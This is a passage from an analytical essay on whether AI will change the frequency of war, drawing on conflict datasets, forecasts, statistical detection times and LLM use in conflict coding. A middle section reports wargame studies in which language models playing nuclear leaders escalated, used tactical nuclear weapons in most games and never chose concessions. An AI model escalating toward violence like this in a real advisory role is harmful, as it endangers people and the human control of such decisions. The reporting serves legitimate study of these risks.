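1. the rate of smaller wars
2. the share in which great powers become involved on opposing sides
3. the chance that such a war escalates
4. the chance that efforts to calm it fail

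Two of the figures they cite depend on how conflicts are counted. They describe UCDP's 61 conflicts in 2024 as the most since 1946, but UCDP has since revised that number to 59. They also give a base rate of zero for Cold War proxy conflicts that became great-power wars. Levy's list includes at least one, the Korean War, which began between the two Koreas and drew in the United States and China within months.

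### Claims that AI will make war rarer or change little

Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger comes in the years before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how much progress a rival has made. She thinks AGI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstanding once it exists, so a faster and more open race might be safer. If she is right, the risk of war would rise and then fall. A comparison of the years before and after AGI would make the technology appear to reduce war, even if the race to build it had caused the earlier wars.

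James Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive because no state could rehearse a strike that had to destroy all of an enemy's weapons at once, and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from outside networks. He worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups obtain biological, chemical or radiological weapons. UCDP would record an organized group's attack of this kind as one-sided violence, so the count of wars between states would not change.

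Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, researchers at the American research organization RAND, examined six ways in which AI could lead to war. These were shifts in power, preventive attack, easier aggression, leaders starting a foreign conflict to distract from economic upheaval at home, military accidents, and bad advice from AI systems. They concluded that none was likely to trigger a major war directly, because nuclear deterrence, crisis management and human oversight still restrain governments. A rise in small clashes would not refute this conclusion, which is about major war.

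Others think the effect depends on policy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that agreements on human involvement in early-warning systems could help states avoid wars that neither side wants.

| Source | Mechanism | Event | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and Mueller | Fear of a rival's decisive lead | Great-power war or attacks on AI facilities | More |
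| *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* | Fewer casualties for the attacker | Small conflicts | More |
| AI Frontiers | Arms racing, misjudgement, less time | Nuclear war | More |
| Kempkey and colleagues | Great powers drawn into smaller wars | Great-power war | More |
| Kreps | Uncertainty before AGI, better prediction after | Wars from miscalculation | More, then fewer |
| Fearon | Nuclear deterrence survives | Great-power war | Little |
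| Burdette and colleagues | Existing restraints hold | Major war | Little |

If there were many small clashes but no war between great powers over the next twenty years, the second row and the last two rows would all look correct.

### Crises played by language models

Some researchers have tried to get evidence sooner by having large language models, the systems behind chatbots, run imaginary states. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes an early example by Rivera and colleagues (2024). All five models they tested escalated at first, but violent and nuclear actions were rare.

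Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

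At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Claude used them in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The games reached all-out nuclear war three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent.

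GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios, because each scenario either always had a deadline or never did.

The 95 per cent figure is a share of games, which averaged about 31 decisions each, but the commentary in AI Frontiers repeats it as if the models had resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) measured single decisions in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the country and wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. The choices in the escalation scenarios came from the MID hostility levels, with separate options for conventional and nuclear force.

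Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers, and most of these choices were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the model most likely to choose no escalation.

The two studies' results differ less than the figures of 1.9 and 95 per cent suggest. If each of the 31 decisions in one of Payne's games carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, 45 per cent of such games would include it. The remaining gap between 45 and 95 per cent could come from the different models, the continuing crisis or the deadlines.

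Neither figure is a rate of war. All of Payne's games began inside a crisis, whereas most pairs of states have no active dispute in a given year. *Revenge of the Experts* (Rao, 2026) reports how crises since 1945 ended, using the International Crisis Behavior data that Hung also used. About a quarter involved no violence, a third minor clashes, and another quarter serious clashes, while 17 per cent became full-scale wars. Crises that opened with violence reached serious clashes or war 61 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for those that opened with nonviolent military moves. Researchers should therefore expect much more escalation in games that start with shots fired than in games that start with a mobilization.

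The number of wars also depends on how many crises occur, which these games do not measure. If AI advice raised the share of crises that become wars from 17 to 25 per cent while better intelligence cut the number of crises by a third, there would be about as many wars as before. In the model that Kempkey and colleagues use, simulations can help estimate only two of the quantities, escalation and failure to calm a conflict.

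The set-up affects even those quantities. Payne told the model in one scenario that its opportunity might not come again, and he calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial". *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis that abstract computer wargames produce more escalation because they hide the death and suffering war causes. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) warns that models' behaviour reflects their training and instructions, so it is an uncertain guide to what human leaders would do. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear decisions.

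The models' answers are also unstable, and were the same across all five runs for only 43 per cent of Jensen and colleagues' escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea than when advising any other country, so a model's average depends on which countries the researchers include.

Comparing models with people in the same game is more informative because it estimates what changes when a model replaces a person. Jensen and colleagues cite a comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six newer models the same materials and choices that people had received in four simulations at American universities. These comparisons don't measure how often real crises would begin or how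 often a leader would follow a model's advice.

### No date of acquisition and no comparison group

Disputed dates for when a state acquired nuclear weapons are usually a few years apart, and only nine states have the weapons today, so the rest provide an imperfect comparison group. Researchers studying AI have neither a similarly narrow range of dates nor a similar comparison group. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that nuclear technology needs visible facilities, while military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. An outside observer may be unable to tell whether a data centre serves a bank or an army.

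Researchers could date AI adoption from when an army first uses AI in logistics, when it first uses AI to choose targets, or when AI first influences a decision to fight. These dates could be many years apart. According to AI Frontiers, all sides used AI in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, and American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. But nobody has linked AI to the decision to go to war. A researcher who dates adoption from targeting would count the conflict as a war between two states with AI, while one who dates it from influence on decisions to fight might count it as a war without AI.

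Even an agreed adoption date might not help, because so many states are adopting AI at once. Suppose 180 of 195 states did so within a few years. The other 15 would form 105 pairs. Beiser-McGrath's table gives a war rate of about 0.014 per cent a year for pairs that were not both nuclear-armed. At that rate, the 105 pairs would fight about one war every 70 years. Researchers would have to rely almost entirely on comparing the world before and after adoption, and anything else that changed in the same years could explain the difference.

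Preventive wars complicate before-and-after comparisons. If a state attacks to stop a rival from acquiring powerful AI, the war begins before the rival has it. The comparison would count that war in the period without AI and so understate AI's contribution to war.

States without advanced AI would not be a reliable comparison group either, because they may change their behaviour out of fear of states that have it. Researchers could instead compare armies that rely heavily on AI with those that rely on it less. But armies have good reasons to hide how much they use AI, and states that expect to fight are probably the most eager to adopt it.

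### How long a change would take to detect

Suppose that researchers agreed on a date and simply counted events from then on. If the events follow the Poisson process that Pinker and Clauset used, the square root of their number has a standard deviation of about one half, unless the number is very small. This gives an approximate formula for T, the number of years needed to distinguish a new yearly rate r1 from an old one r0:

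T = (2.487 / (2 × (√r1 − √r0)))²

The number 2.487 is the sum of 1.645, which limits false alarms to 5 per cent in a one-sided test, and 0.842, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change.

In the Correlates of War (COW) data, interstate wars began at a rate of about 0.52 a year from 1823 to 2003. If AI doubled that rate, detecting the change would take about 17 years. In that time the old rate would produce about nine wars and the new rate about 18, and a researcher would need to count at least 15 to reject the old rate. Detecting a rise of 30 per cent would take about 150 years.

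The formula works for any kind of event. To detect a doubling, researchers must wait until the old rate would have produced about nine events, and to detect a 30 per cent rise, about 79. COW's list has about 12.5 militarized disputes a year, so a doubling would show after about nine months and a 30 per cent rise after about six years.

| Event | Old rate per year | Time to detect a doubling | Time to detect a halving | Time to detect a 30% rise |
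|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militarized disputes (COW) | 12.5 | 9 months | 17 months | 6 years |
| Interstate wars (COW) | 0.52 | 17 years | 35 years | 150 years |
| Large interstate wars (Clauset) | 0.13 | 68 years | 136 years | 590 years |
| Great-power wars since 1816 (Levy) | 0.062 | 145 years | 290 years | 1,300 years |

Several of the most serious claims about AI concern great-power war, the last row of the table. If AI doubled the rate of such wars in 2026, researchers counting them probably could not prove it until about 2170.

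These detection times are too short because the formula assumes the old rate is known exactly. If researchers estimate it from COW's 181 years, the wait for a doubling grows only to 19 years, but the wait for a 30 per cent rise grows to about 900. The old rate may also be out of date. Reiter counted 17 years without a new interstate war by 2020, with one arguable exception. At 0.52 wars a year, the chance of no new war in any given 17 years is about 1 in 7,000. If the current rate is nearer one war every ten years, a doubling would take about 90 years to detect.

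The formula also assumes that events are independent, but disputes often are not, as the 84 attacks on shipping in the Tanker War show. If disputes came in groups of three, each wait would be about three times as long, and a 30 per cent rise would take 19 years to detect instead of six. Writers disagree about whether AI will make war more or less frequent, so a test for changes in both directions would be fairer, but it would make every wait about 27 per cent longer. Researchers who repeat the test each year as new data arrive will also have a false alarm rate above 5 per cent unless they correct for the repeated testing.

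Counting disputes gives an answer sooner than counting wars, but a less relevant one, because disputes can become more common while wars become rarer. COW's dispute data also end in 2014, so nobody can use them to study the AI period until coders add more recent years.

### Forecasts and their thresholds

Forecasters can estimate the risk of war without waiting for these data, but an estimate means little without the rule for deciding whether the event happened. *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, on the public forecasting website Metaculus, collected about 3,300 forecasts, which put the chance at 22 per cent in September 2026. *When will "World War Three" start?*, on the prediction-market site Manifold, quotes the criteria. The war must kill at least 10 million people, and the countries involved must represent at least 30 per cent of world economic output or half of world population.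 A country counts as involved if it suffered or directly caused at least 1,000 deaths in combat.

Since 1816, only the two world wars clearly meet these conditions. Two wars in 210 years imply a 20 per cent chance of at least one in the 24 years before 2050. The forecast almost exactly matches this base rate, although the page lists the expected arrival of AGI among the factors that raise the risk.

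If separate wars merge into a world war, Manifold dates the world war to the start of the earliest of those wars. If the war in Ukraine became part of a world war in 2030, the world war's start date would be 2022 or earlier. Forecasts for the next few years therefore include the chance that wars already under way will merge.

Lowering the threshold from 10 million deaths to 1 million should raise the forecast, but it is unclear by how much. *How bad could a war get* reports that published estimates of the power-law exponent α for battle deaths range from 1.35 to 1.74, with a mean of 1.60. At the mean, wars that pass 1 million deaths are about four times as common as wars that pass 10 million, which would raise the forecast from 22 to about 63 per cent. Across the full range of estimates, the forecast would be between 43 and 75 per cent.

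A count of past wars suggests a smaller increase. With the lower threshold, the Korean War would qualify along with the two world wars, because its participants made up more than 30 per cent of the world economy. Three wars in 210 years give a base rate of 29 per cent, and counting the Vietnam War as a fourth gives 37 per cent. The historical count is probably the better guide, since most wars in the power-law estimates involve too few large countries to meet the economic condition. But its base rate changes by eight percentage points depending on whether one borderline war, Vietnam, is included.

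Metaculus' *Will a new war or a substantial escalation to a previous war* (2025) lists a related forecast, in which 60 forecasters give an 8 per cent chance that a world war will have occurred within five years of AGI. At the historical rate of two in 210 years, the chance in any five years is about 5 per cent, so they expect AGI to raise the risk by a factor of roughly 1.7. A change of this size in events so rare would take about 2,000 years to detect, so testing the forecast against the record is not practical.

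Another forecast put the chance of at least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027 at 8 per cent. The two countries fought four such wars from 1947 to 2024 if Kargil counts and three if it does not, which gives a chance over two years of 10 or 7 per cent respectively. The threshold mattered more than the choice between these base rates. According to the two governments' figures, the fighting of May 2025 killed about 80 people, so a question with a threshold of 50 deaths would have resolved as yes.

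Forecasters also gave a 49 per cent chance of armed conflict between the United States and China that kills at least 100 people before 2050. If deaths in such a conflict followed the same power law as wars in general, with an exponent of 1.60, it would have only about a one in a thousand chance of reaching 10 million deaths. But a forecaster quoted by Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, gave a war between the United States and China, or between Russia and NATO, about a one in two chance of killing that many people. Wars in general are a poor guide to a war between two nuclear-armed powers, and there are too few cases to measure how much the risk differs.

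Surveys of experts often set no threshold for what counts as a war. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* questioned 447 strategists and forecasters from 72 countries in late 2025. Its summary, *Welcome to 2036* (2026), reports that 40 per cent foresaw another world war within ten years. According to Semafor's *Fears of global war grow among security experts* (2025), the previous year's survey described a world war as a multifront conflict among great powers, and the result was also 40 per cent.

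This figure is the share of experts who expected a world war, not the average probability they gave it. If respondents answered yes whenever they thought the chance was above one half, that average could have been anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent. The base rate is just as uncertain without a threshold for what counts as a world war. Over ten years, it is 9 per cent for wars like the two world wars and 46 per cent for great-power wars, based on Levy's list from 1816 to 1945.

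The definition of a great power matters too. Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question *When will be the next "Great Power" war?* had a median forecast of July 2035. Metaculus recorded the answer as 21 April 2024, although no war between major powers in the usual sense began that month. A similar question, which defines great powers by economic output, population or a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council, had a median forecast of April 2045.

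### Language models as coders of conflict

AI could also change the recorded number of conflicts without changing how often they occur. Researchers are testing whether language models can code conflict events from news reports. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) examines this for West Africa. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025) found models useful to human coders but not good enough to replace them.

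Agreement with human coders is not enough to show that a model follows a dataset's coding rules. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) treats a model's predictive performance and its adherence to the rules separately. A model could match the human label on most reports and still ignore, for example, UCDP's rule that deaths count towards the threshold separately for each pair of opponents. Most reports concern cases where this rule makes no difference, so the errors would fall among the small conflicts that determine a trend.

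A highly accurate model can also produce many false entries, because most news articles do not describe events that belong in the data. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) matched 54,669 articles to events in UCDP's data and left about 2.1 million others with the same search terms unmatched. Some of these used the language of war for sport, business or disease. A model that found all the matched articles and correctly rejected 99 per cent of the others would still accept about 21,000 unmatched articles, or 28 per cent of everything it accepted. A person would have to read those articles to find out whether any described real clashes that UCDP's coders had left out.

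Automated coding could lower the count as well. UCDP's coders often use knowledge from outside an article to identify the armed groups in an event. A model that read each article alone might split 40 deaths from one group's conflict evenly between two groups, leaving both below UCDP's threshold.

Still, in the long run AI is more likely to make conflict appear to increase, because current datasets miss events. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) notes that ACLED undercounts events in countries with little media access, and that GDELT, a database generated automatically from news articles, relies heavily on English-language sources. Models that read local languages would find more events in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia, and violence there could appear to grow because more of it was recorded.

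Suppose coders found 70 per cent of the deaths in each small conflict before automation and 90 per cent afterwards. A conflict would then need about 28 actual deaths to reach a recorded total of 25, down from about 36. If small conflicts follow a power law with the average exponent of 1.60, the number of recorded conflicts would rise by about 16 per cent with no change in the fighting. UCDP's count of state-based conflicts would rise from 65 to about 75.

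The effect would be larger on the count of disputes, which have no minimum number of deaths. Researchers can get an answer fastest from this count, but it is also the easiest to distort. If coders had found 70 per cent of disputes and now found 90 per cent, the recorded rate would rise by 29 per cent even if disputes were no more frequent. Researchers would detect that rise after about six years and could easily mistake it for an effect of AI on governments.

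Researchers could reduce the problem by running the same model over old and new news reports and having people check a random sample from each period to estimate how many events the model missed. They could also test whether the increase appears among events with many deaths, which earlier coders were less likely to miss. But the model can only detect events that someone reported, so if fewer reporters covered remote borders in the past, it would still find fewer clashes there in the older reports.
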